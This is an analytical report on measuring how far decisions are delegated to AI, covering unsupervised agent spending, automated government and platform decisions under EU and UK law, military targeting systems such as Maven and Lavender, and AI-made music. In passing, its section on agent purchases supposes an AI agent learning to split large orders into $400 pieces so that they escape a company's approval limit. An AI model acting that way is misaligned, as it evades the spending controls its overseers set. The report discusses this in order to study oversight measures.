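Income from AI currently belongs to people and companies. Kulveit and colleagues want a separate category partly because they think some AI systems may one day effectively own themselves. For now, the more pressing question is which people benefit. Barr described one future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity, as the internet did, and another in which the gains go to the owners of a few winning companies. AI's share of GDP could be the same in both. Measuring how concentrated ownership of AI income is across households would better distinguish the two.

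People could keep an income and still lose influence, however. If every citizen held an equal stake in the AI companies through a national fund, labour's share of income could fall to 10% without anyone going hungry. But most citizens would be unable to strike and would have no more say over the companies than a typical pension saver has now.

Production can also be highly automated and still serve people. For example, AI might do all the work in two economies. In the first, it bakes bread, builds houses and treats patients for human customers. In the second, it mostly builds data centres, which run AI systems that plan more data centres. AI's share of production is 100% in both, but human demand directs production only in the first. Consumer spending makes up 70% of US GDP, which suggests that the US is still much closer to the first.

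A long fall in that share would be a better warning than a rise in automation, though an imperfect one. Investment in data centres may serve consumers later. Training made up 40% of the AI island's output in 2025, but that figure follows from the assumptions about computing and prices, so it isn't evidence that AI is producing for its own use. People can also be recorded as the buyers while an AI system chooses what they buy.

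The source of buyers' money also matters. Rich countries get much of their revenue from taxes on income and payrolls, and Korinek and McKelvey worry that finance ministries have no good way to see how fast AI might erode this revenue. The share of government revenue that comes from people's work would be a useful indicator for the gradual disempowerment argument, because it tracks one reason states have for keeping their citizens productive and content. Governments already have the data, but the figure would need careful interpretation, since a tax reform could change it suddenly.

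### Purchases and corporate decisions left to AI

Unsupervised spending by AI comes closer to control than most of these figures do:

unsupervised share = value of purchases AI makes without approval ÷ value of all purchases

No official statistic measures AI's share of production, income or spending. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) treats the rise of AI agents as a redistribution of tasks among people, agents, robots and protocols, which job counts would largely miss. Coyle and Poquiz warn that spending on software will give only some indication of what agents do. A firm might pay $100 a month for a purchasing agent that spends $1 million of the firm's money, and the accounts would record both sums without linking them. Banks and card networks could supply the link if each payment record showed whether an agent started the payment and whether a person approved it.

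The unsupervised share of spending would depend heavily on how approval is defined. Suppose a company lets its agent spend up to $500 at a time. The agent makes 1,000 purchases of $400 on its own, and a manager approves ten of $100,000 each. The unsupervised share is 99% by count but 29% by value. If the agent learned to split large orders into $400 pieces, the share by value would rise to 100% without any change in the company's policy. It is also unclear whether purchases count as approved if a manager approved the whole year's budget in January. Companies should therefore report the limits they set as well as the amounts spent.

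Sales between agents can also inflate measures of agent spending. If two agents sell the same $100 item back and forth 1,000 times, they generate $100,000 of transactions but produce nothing. GDP avoids this by counting only final products. A measure of agent spending should at least separate purchases for people's use from resale between agents.

There is even less evidence on corporate decisions. Coyle and Poquiz give examples of operational choices that firms have partly handed to AI. Walmart and Target use it to forecast demand and manage stock, and Qantas uses it to plan flight routes. Such choices involve a lot of money over a year, but managers can check the results against sales or fuel bills and go back to the old method.

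The indicator Kulveit and colleagues proposed is about major decisions, such as acquisitions, closures and large investments. The adoption surveys don't cover these. A business survey could ask directors whether AI proposed the option they chose for each of their last five investments above a set size, and whether they saw any alternatives it hadn't proposed. It could also ask whether anyone had rejected AI's advice in the past year. Directors might not know the answers, and some would have reason to exaggerate their own part in the decisions.

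SemiAnalysis suggests a way to check such claims from outside. It ranks evidence that AI can do a job, from benchmark results at the bottom, through a firm's statement that it uses AI in production, to a firm's successful defense of AI's work in court and, at the top, an insurer's willingness to cover AI's mistakes. SemiAnalysis had found no cases of the two strongest kinds. An insurer that covered a company's AI-made investment decisions would need to know which decisions AI had made, and might keep better records of delegation than the company does.

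## Auditing decisions about people that no human reviews

Companies rarely record whether AI proposed an acquisition, but tax offices, lenders and social media platforms log nearly every decision they make about a person. Those logs make it possible to count the decisions that take effect without human review. Most published figures measure something else, such as the number of computer systems or automation of every kind, including programs much older than today's AI.

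### What the law counts as solely automated

A solely automated decision is one that takes effect without meaningful human involvement. The idea comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to such a decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online loan has such an effect, but the automatic choice of the next song in a playlist presumably doesn't. Organisations may make decisions with these effects only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

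The hard cases are those where a person makes the final choice but mostly follows a computer's score. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it described its method in broad terms and withheld the details as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

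The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself a solely automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It had also pointed out that if producing the score didn't count as a decision, nobody would have to give the applicant an explanation, since SCHUFA wouldn't be the decision-maker and the bank wouldn't know how the score worked.

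The ruling helps auditors because it makes attribution partly measurable. If a bank refuses 970 of every 1,000 applicants who score below a certain level, the score probably determines the outcome in nearly all of those cases, even if employees sign the letters. If the bank refuses only 600, its staff must be using other information. The judges didn't set a percentage, though, and a high one isn't conclusive, because a careful loan officer may agree with a score that is usually right. Three banks may also refuse the same person because of one score. It is probably best to count these as three refusals, since that is what the applicant experiences, and to record that they share a source.

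The EU may still change Article 22. The European Commission proposed rewriting it to state when solely automated decisions are allowed. A compromise text from May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the right not to be subject to such decisions. This keeps the ban in principle that the judges in the SCHUFA case had endorsed, as Barczentewicz (2026) explains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*. A non-binding explanatory passage in the text also lets a firm treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Barczentewicz, who wants looser rules, regrets that the passage isn't binding. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Until the two agree on a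 law, the existing Article 22 applies.

Since 5 February 2026, UK organisations have generally been free to make solely automated decisions as long as they provide safeguards, whereas before they needed one of a few narrow exceptions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it or ask for a person to intervene. A decision still counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. In hiring, for example, meaningful involvement requires someone with the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect, according to the legal directory Chambers.

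This change could make any UK statistics harder to compare over time. The old rules gave firms a reason to describe their software as "decision support" and keep a person nominally in charge. That reason is now weaker, so firms may report more solely automated decisions in 2026 even if they run the same software in the same way. Analysts should mark February 2026 as a break in the series, and may need to mark another when the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, finalises its guidance on what meaningful involvement is. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described that guidance as forthcoming in November 2026.

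### Registers list systems

Governments have set up public registers to show where they use algorithms. The UK requires central government departments to publish details of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact directly with the public. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the UK register listed more than 100 systems in November 2025. They included tools for detecting welfare fraud, choosing which taxpayers to investigate and scoring the risk of claims for Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes. The Netherlands has a similar register, and US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses.

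Each entry in these registers covers a system or a use, however many decisions it involves. A tool that scores two million benefit claims a year adds one entry, and so does a tool that helps plan 200 inspections. If a department switched off the small tool and doubled its use of the large one, the register would get shorter even though more people were affected. An increase in entries may also only mean that departments have registered systems they were already using. A register is still a good place to start an audit because it names systems to ask about.

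Surveys of businesses have a similar limitation. The same ICO document reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data used automated decision-making in 2024, rising to 10% of large ones. Most loan applicants could still be getting an automated answer, since a few big lenders handle a large part of the market. In finance, 75% of firms used AI and 55% of their AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only 2% of the automated applications were fully autonomous. Most of the 55% would probably not count as solely automated in law, so the measured share depends heavily on the definition used.

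Two public sources count decisions. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020) covers Swedish government agencies, and the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects online platforms' decisions to remove or restrict content.

| Source | Unit | Separates AI from older automation? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and Dutch registers | System | Sometimes, in the description | Number of decisions |
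| US federal inventory | Use of AI | Yes, it covers only AI | Number of decisions |
| UK business survey | Firm | Partly | How much each firm automates |
| Swedish audit | Decision | Yes | Covers one year |
| EU moderation database | Decision | No | Who could have changed the result |

### Sweden's 121 million automated decisions

The Swedish auditors surveyed government agencies about their decisions on private individuals and companies in 2019. The thirteen agencies that replied had made 148 million decisions. Of these, 137 million went through a process that was at least partly automated, and 121 million (82% of the total) were fully automated. According to the auditors, AI made none of these decisions. Sweden had been automating such decisions since the 1970s.

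A register of the agencies' automated processes would have had 112 entries. Three agencies, which handle social insurance, tax and transport, made 80% of the automated decisions in only 46 of those processes. These averaged about 2 million decisions each, compared with fewer than 400,000 for the other 66. Counting processes would have missed this difference.

The auditors then looked closely at parental benefit, income tax and learner's driving permits. They were fairly positive about automation. People got faster decisions at no extra administrative cost, and treatment became more equal because every case went through the same automatic checks. The auditors advised the transport agency to consider automating more of its work on learner's permits. They mainly criticized the agencies for doing far too little to find out whether the automated decisions were correct. Staff also checked too few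 of the cases at high risk of fraud or error, and in some cases the agencies had no clear, readable record of how the computer had reached its result.

The government sent its formal reply in February 2021, according to the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament. At least one of the three agencies, the social insurance agency, also uses machine learning to help select cases for checks. Hentschel Lund (2024), in *Automatiserat beslutsfattande inom offentlig förvaltning*, describes how the agency's tool reviews claims from parents who stay home with a sick child and flags possible fraud to case officers. A survey that recorded only who made the final decision would show no AI in these cases, even though the tool helps choose which parents an officer investigates.

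### Fixed rules and learned models

With a fixed rule, people choose the condition that decides a case, such as rejecting any claim from a household above a certain income, and a programmer writes it into software. A learned model gets its conditions from data about past cases. It might give a claim a high risk score because of a combination of features that nobody chose in advance. Both can produce solely automated decisions, and Article 22 doesn't distinguish between them.

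Suppose clerks in a benefits office make 20 of every 100 decisions and fixed rules make the other 80. The office could then change in two ways, and an indicator of delegation to AI has to distinguish between them.

| | Clerks | Fixed rules | Learned model | Automated share | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Rules take over more cases | 5 | 95 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
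| A model replaces the rules | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80% | 80% |

An analyst who tracks only the automated share would see the first change as a big advance for AI and miss the second. Sweden's 82% would also seem to show that AI had taken over most of the state's decision-making by 2019.

The second change matters because it alters who chooses the conditions. Parliament can change an income limit by passing a law, and a claimant's lawyer can read the limit and argue that the office applied it wrongly. A learned model's conditions may be impossible to write down in that form, and they can change when the agency retrains the model on newer cases, even if no official wanted to change the policy.

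People can also lose influence to software that follows fixed rules and uses no AI. The Swedish agencies told the auditors that translating legislation into code was critical to getting decisions right, so programmers had some influence over what the law meant in practice. Software that has grown for forty years may contain thousands of rules that no current employee understands. This is a good reason to measure fixed-rule automation, but separately from delegation to AI.

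Some systems are hard to classify. SCHUFA scores people by predicting their behaviour from the past behaviour of others with similar characteristics. This is learning from data, but lenders used statistical scores long before the current wave of AI. Giving such scores their own category would stop them from inflating the AI figure. Rules that an AI system drafts and a person approves are even harder to classify, because the finished rule looks the same as one that an official wrote. An auditor would have to ask where the rule came from.

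### The EU's record of content moderation

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms have to explain to users why they removed or restricted something and file a copy of each explanation in the Commission's database. In early September 2026, the database's front page showed about 3.8 billion decisions by 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Platforms had labelled 43% of them fully automated, or about 1.6 billion, which is about 9 million a day.

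No other public source records so many individual decisions. We can infer little about platforms in general from the 43%, however, because a few platforms file nearly all the decisions. In *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, Maynard reports that Google Shopping alone files the large majority, nearly all of them removals of product listings, and warns that almost any total across platforms mostly measures Google Shopping.

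Suppose Google Shopping filed 60% of the decisions. The overall automation rate would be about 43% whether Google Shopping automated 72% of its decisions and every other platform automated none, or Google Shopping automated 5% and every other platform automated all of theirs. The rate could also move by many points because one company had reorganised its product listings. It gives a removed product listing the same weight as a suspended account, so it needs some form of weighting by stakes.

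Looking at platforms separately removes this problem but reveals another. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the summary reports that eight large social media platforms have to publish with all 630 million decisions those platforms filed for the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Decisions filed | Label in the database | Conflicting or missing evidence |
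|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | about 237 million | None fully automated | Their own reports describe extensive automated moderation |
| TikTok | about 169 million | 91% fully automated | Filed nothing on 36 days |
| Pinterest | about 169 million | 99% partly automated | Its own report gives a very high fully automated share |
| X | about 0.2 million | Almost none automated | Its own report lists 20.9 million actions on its own initiative |

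X's label is also hard to believe because X usually acted on content the same day users posted it, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible without automation.

These labels have a large effect on the total. TikTok's automated decisions made up 24% of everything the eight platforms filed. If Facebook and Instagram relabelled half of their decisions as fully automated, the fully automated share across all eight platforms would rise by 19 percentage points with no change in moderation. The number of decisions isn't reliable either. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its rules for user content, but only 170,000 of these were in the database.

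The database is most useful for following one platform at a time, and only if that platform's labels roughly match its own reports. TikTok's 91% is among the more credible figures by that standard, because the automated share of the actions it took on its own initiative was fairly similar in the database and in its reports, although the reports contained many more of these actions. An analyst who wants a single figure could take the median across a fixed set of platforms, so that Google Shopping counts only once. The database's front page covers only the most recent six months, but monthly data by platform go back to September 2023.

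Even if every platform filed perfectly, the database would still have two gaps. The label "fully automated" covers both a filter that blocks a list of banned words and a learned model that judges whether a post is hateful. And as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes, each published statement names the platform but not the role or body within it that made the decision. Nobody can use the database to find out whether a moderator could have stopped a particular removal.

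### How to audit case logs

Filling these gaps requires access to an organisation's own records. An audit would have five steps, illustrated here with a benefits agency that makes a million decisions a year.

**1. The auditor lists the types of decision**, starting with what happens to people, because starting with software would miss decisions that staff don't think of as automated. *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system* (Kaun, 2020) describes how Kaun's project did this from outside the agencies, using Sweden's freedom of information rules to ask them about all automated decisions that directly affected a person. A benefits agency, for example, might report 900,000 renewals, 90,000 new claims and 10,000 suspensions. In other fields, the step that settles the outcome can come well before the official decision.

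| Field | Case to count | Where automation may settle it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Award, refusal or suspension | A risk score selects claims for investigation |
| Tax | Annual assessment or penalty | A model chooses whom to audit |
| Visas | Application | Software sends some applicants for much closer checks |
| Credit | Application or change of limit | An outside agency supplies a score |
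| Insurance | Quote, refusal or claim | A website offers a price nobody would accept |
| Hiring | Applicant, not vacancy | A filter rejects people before anyone reads their application |
| Online content | Removal, restriction or suspension | A system shows a post to fewer people |

**2. Obtain the case logs.** For each case, the auditor needs the outcome, when it took effect, any score, the version of the rule or model that produced it, and a record of which employees opened the case and when. The log should have separate entries for selecting, scoring and deciding, each marked as done by a person, a fixed rule or a learned model. Without separate entries, the audit would miss the Swedish fraud tool. Some decisions create no case, such as an insurer's website declining to give a quote, so the auditor has to look for them in web logs or by sending test applications.

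**3. Draw a sample of each type.** A random sample of 1,000 from the whole agency would contain about ten suspensions, which is too few to learn anything about the decisions that hurt people most. Taking 400 of each type gives a margin of error of at most five percentage points for each. The auditor then has to scale the results back up. Suppose nobody could have changed 98% of the renewals, 40% of the new claims and 25% of the suspensions before they took effect:

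(900,000 × 98% + 90,000 × 40% + 10,000 × 25%) ÷ 1,000,000 = 92%

Simply pooling the 1,200 sampled cases would give 54%. The agency should publish the three separate figures along with the 92%, because renewals almost entirely determine the total.

**4. Trace who could have changed each result.** The auditor looks for a person who was shown the case, had the authority to decide differently, and had time to do so before the decision took effect. Software permissions and timestamps are better evidence than job descriptions. If a program suspends payments at two in the morning and an officer sees the list at nine, nobody could have prevented the suspensions, even if the agency's policy says that officers review them. If someone could have changed the result, the auditor can apply the reasoning from the SCHUFA case and check how often the outcome matched the score. The auditor needs a separate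 test to find out whether the people named in the log actually review anything.

An official who set the income limit could also have changed the result, but for everyone at once, so the auditor should record that person separately. The auditor can usually name who set a fixed rule, but for a learned model may be able to name only the person who approved its use.

**5. Recording appeals and reversals.** If 500 of the 10,000 people whose benefits the agency suspended appeal and 300 win, the reversal rate is 60% of appeals but only 3% of suspensions. Neither figure is the error rate, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and many people with good cases never do.

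Content moderation has the same problem on a larger scale. Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). At the 2026 rate, platforms would file about 15 billion decisions in two years, so they reversed very roughly a third of one per cent. Yet Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, disagreed with the platform in 65% of the cases it decided on content removed under rules on restricted goods and services. Experienced staff could get closer to the true error rate by deciding a random sample of cases again without seeing the first result, the sort of follow-up that the Swedish auditors found lacking. Outsiders often can't do this because platforms rarely give the Appeals Centre the content behind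 an account suspension.

The log should also show who or what made each reversal. If a learned model also decides the appeals, a healthy reversal rate doesn't mean that people can overturn decisions. A falling rate may mean that the first decisions have improved or that claimants have stopped believing an appeal is worth the trouble, so the auditor needs the number of appeals as well as the share that succeed.

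## Measuring delegation in military decisions

People can appeal a decision to suspend their benefits but not an air strike, and armed forces usually keep their records of how they chose the target secret. The public learns about AI's part in these choices from a few official figures, unnamed insiders who spoke to journalists, and companies that sell the software. Most of the figures describe only one stage of the decision.

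### Six stages in the use of force

Armed forces call the sequence from detecting a target to checking the result a "kill chain". The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* lists six steps: find, fix (establish the exact position), track, target (choose a weapon), engage and assess. It has no separate steps for choosing which detected objects to attack or for authorising the attack. These choices matter most for delegation, so a list designed for measurement should include both.

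| Stage | What happens | What AI's share would count |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Something of interest turns up in video, images or signals | Detections that AI made first |
| Identify | The object gets a label, such as "missile launcher" | Labels that AI assigned and nobody changed |
| Nominate | The object goes on a list of proposed targets | Targets that AI proposed first |
| Approve | Someone authorises the attack | Attacks that no person authorised individually |
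| Strike | A weapon reaches the target | Attacks that the weapon finished without an operator |
| Assess | Someone checks the damage and may order another strike | Damage assessments that AI made |

The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military, supports nearly all of these stages. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system draws a yellow box around possible targets in live video, ranks the aircraft and other units that could strike them, and lets the user order the strike and watch the result. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), Maven can also review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Its assessment of one strike can therefore lead directly to the next targets it nominates.

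Task & Purpose reports that US military leaders have repeatedly given assurances that people will remain the final decision-makers on strikes. That could be true even if AI proposed nearly all the targets. For example, an officer might approve all 1,000 targets that a command strikes in a month, of which AI first proposed 960 and analysts proposed 40. People would have made all of the approvals, but AI would have made 96% of the nominations. Like the managers who read only the top-ranked job applications, the officer could not have considered a target that never reached the list. This power to influence outcomes by choosing which options decision-makers see is called agenda control.

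A 2019 raid in Syria shows how much can depend on the first stage. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that as US forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. A person made the decision to strike, but it arose only because Maven had detected the vehicle. Maven's role became public only in 2026.

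### Five indicators and who holds the data

| Indicator | Calculation | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| AI's nomination share | Targets AI proposed first ÷ all targets struck | The command, in its software logs |
| Time per approval | Time between opening a target's file and approving it | The command, in the same logs |
| Refusal rate | Proposed targets that people refused ÷ all proposed targets | The command and its legal advisers |
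| Targets per analyst | Targets produced ÷ analysts who worked on them | The command, in target lists and staffing records |
| Link-free share | Weapons able to finish an attack without a link to an operator ÷ all weapons | Procurement agencies and manufacturers |

The nomination share is the most informative of these measures, but it is hard to establish whether a person or AI nominated a target first. According to Hvylya, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a database of thousands of potential targets assembled from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. If an analyst entered a radar station in 2019 and Maven moved it to the top of the list in 2026, the log should record both that the analyst found it and that AI prioritized it for a strike.

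Outsiders can't work out how long officers spent approving each target from the pace of a campaign. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in February 2026, or one every 86 seconds. If 50 officers had each reviewed targets for eight hours, they could have spent 24 minutes on each one, but five officers would have had less than two and a half. Planners may also have approved many of the targets weeks earlier.

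A low refusal rate may mean that the proposals were good or that nobody checked them. The rate is more useful when broken down by source, because an officer who refuses 15% of analysts' proposals but only 1% of an AI system's is either working with an excellent system or trusting it too much.

The number of targets produced per analyst measures productivity and gives some indication of whether people could take the work back. A command that now needs 20 people for work that once took 2,000 can't quickly return to the old method. It could measure its dependence on the software by switching it off during an exercise and counting the targets its staff can still produce.

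### Israel's targeting systems

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources said officers could adopt its lists without thoroughly checking why someone was on them. One said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man (Longreads, 2024). Lavender identified 37,000 alleged targets, according to UPI (2024), which cited The Guardian. The Conversation describes another system, Habsora, that proposed buildings as targets "almost automatically", and a third that alerted the army when a marked person came home.

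The IDF, Israel's army, replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected civilian harm.

These accounts conflict more on what the software does than on how people checked its output, because the army described its rules and Abraham's sources described practice. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. With logs of approval times, researchers could measure how common such brief checks were. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, finds that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but says that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

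Sources also said the army approved extensive use of Lavender after a random sample suggested 90% accuracy, according to Ynet. If that rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake, and checking that a target was male would have removed few of them. But people chose to accept that error rate, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) argues that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. Like a bank's minimum credit score, such a threshold determines the outcome of thousands of cases at once, so an audit should record who set it.

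### US targeting up to 2026

The White House said the US struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. Officials have said on the record that Maven helped identify targets and choose how to attack them, but they have given no figure for its share. The closest thing to one comes from unnamed sources quoted in The Washington Post. According to Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, they told the Post that Maven, running on Anthropic's Claude, "suggested hundreds of targets", gave their coordinates and ranked them. Even if that is accurate, the AI may have drawn many of those targets from the command's existing database.

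Estimates of the productivity gain vary widely. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as one of more than 2,000 people did in the 2003 Iraq war, roughly a hundredfold gain. According to Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 analysts needed six months to prepare 1,000 targets in 2003, while one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. His numbers imply a gain of 650 to 1,300 times and, for someone working 40-hour weeks, less than five minutes of work per target. Sankar has a product to sell, and the exercises are better evidence, although they weren't combat.

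Maven's user numbers are less helpful because they measure only adoption. CSIS's figures imply about 80,000 users, and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October 2026.

A dispute in 2026 gave a better indication of how hard it would be to stop using the technology. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not easily turn on other models in classified systems. The time it takes to replace a model would be a useful sixth indicator.

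The worst known error of the campaign shows why records of target nominations matter. On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports a preliminary finding by Central Command that its maps didn't show the building's conversion from military to civilian use, and that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. A log of who or what put the school on the list, and when anyone last checked the entry, could settle what part AI played.

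### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine's defence ministry says its Avengers system identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time, from more than 100,000 video streams a month. The figure covers finding and identifying equipment, but the ministry doesn't explain what it is 70% of. It can't be all Russian equipment, since some never appears on video. The ministry also says that AI can save analysts up to 90% of their time on imagery. It states as a principle that a human always makes the final decision to attack, but gives no data on how people apply it.

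AI also guides drones. An operator picks a target on a screen, and software steers the drone over the last stretch even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, this has raised the strike accuracy of drones flown by video link from 30–50% to around 80%. Although this is a big gain in accuracy, a person may still have chosen the target.

The share of drones that can finish an attack without a link to an operator would therefore overstate delegation. If 60% of an army's drones could finish an attack alone but only 2% could also pick the target, AI could choose the target in at most 2% of drone attacks. An analyst needs both percentages and a count of how often units use each mode, because a drone may carry software that its operator never switches on. That count has to come from the units, since manufacturers know only what they installed.

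### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check the testing, the legal review and whether the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

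Some weapons don't need this review, including defences that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, and may find, identify and prioritise targets as long as an operator selects the ones to attack. The officer who approved 960 AI nominations would meet that condition. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, which probably leaves out much of what Maven does. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA either.

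"Appropriate" sets no minimum for review time, refusals or the information an operator must see. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. Some flexibility makes sense because a ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, while someone planning an air campaign may have weeks. Any minimum the crew could meet would be too low to be useful for the planner. But the Pentagon could set different minimums for different situations. The current phrase is a requirement for the weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it even if its operators approve everything.

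The directive still makes it possible to count weapons reviewed, approved and refused, waivers granted, and documented decisions that a weapon is exempt. These counts would show how readily the Pentagon accepts autonomy, but not how many targets AI chose. They may soon matter more, because the Pentagon has set deadlines for organising a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

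### Could AI reduce civilian harm?

The case for AI support is serious. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Software that gathers the data could give analysts more time to check, for example, whether a building is still a barracks. It could also compare more sources than any person can.

Whether this happens depends on what commanders do with the time saved. By Cukor's figures, ten analysts working a combined 400 hours a week had 12 hours for analysis. If AI raised that to 200 hours, each target would get 20 hours instead of 72 minutes if the analysts still prepared ten targets a week, but only 12 minutes if they prepared 1,000.

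Data from Somalia don't show that US strikes became safer for civilians after Maven arrived in December 2017. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, compared the two years before its arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, as reported by Shabibi. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, so deaths per strike rose by about a third. But the US had also loosened its rules on strikes there and let officers lower in the chain of command approve them. The comparison therefore undercuts the claim that Maven made strikes safer without showing that Maven made them deadlier.

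A proper test of how AI affects civilian harm would need records showing, for every strike, whether AI found or nominated the target, which rules applied, how much civilian harm planners expected and how much occurred. Analysts could then compare AI-nominated and human-nominated strikes of the same type under the same rules. They would also need records of strikes that officers called off because AI had spotted civilians, or they would miss the harm that AI helped prevent. They should measure total harm as well as harm per strike, since halving the harm per strike while tripling the number of strikes would still increase the total. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can run this test now.

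### Reporting despite secrecy

An international treaty is unlikely to produce these data soon. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a UN weapons conference in Geneva failed to launch negotiations on binding rules in November 2026 after Russia rejected the word "negotiate". States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. Shabibi also notes that the UN's definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so even a strong treaty would leave out Maven.

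Verification is also a problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable measurement exists for AI. A drone that needs an operator can look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other after the inspectors leave. The paper suggests that confidence-building measures, in which states share information without agreeing to limits, may be more realistic for now.

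Most of the indicators could be part of such an exchange, because a percentage reveals much less than a target list. A military could publish AI's nomination share and its refusal rate a year late and in broad bands, such as 60–80%, and give exact figures to legislators with security clearance. Cleared auditors could check a random sample of strikes against the logs. Each month, the military could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed an entry. The fingerprint wouldn't prove that the original entries were accurate or complete, so auditors would still need to compare them with strikes that outside groups such as Airwars had recorded.

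## Measuring AI's share of culture and personal judgement

Songs and articles are public, but few come with a record of who or what made them. Researchers have to infer AI's part from the work itself, and then find out whether anyone read or listened to it. Military targeting presents nearly the reverse problem, because armed forces record who chose a target but hide the records.

### Production, attention and selection

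People often run together three different shares:

- production share = items AI made ÷ all items made
- attention share = time or plays that go to AI-made items ÷ all time or plays
- selection share = items people encounter because an algorithm picked them ÷ all items they encounter

Suppose a listener plays 100 songs in a week. Her app queued 60, she searched for the other 40, and AI made three of the 100. AI's attention share is 3% and the selection share is 60%. Her listening doesn't determine the production share, which depends on what other people uploaded.

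Music has the best data because Deezer, a French streaming service, has run its own AI-music detector since early 2025. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks get only 1–3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, with plays faked to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, real listening to AI music could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams.

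AI makes about half of the new music on Deezer, but people hardly listen to it, partly because Deezer keeps tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. A rival that recommended such tracks could receive the same uploads and have a much higher attention share. Deezer's 1–3% therefore doesn't measure what listeners would choose if the service treated all tracks alike.

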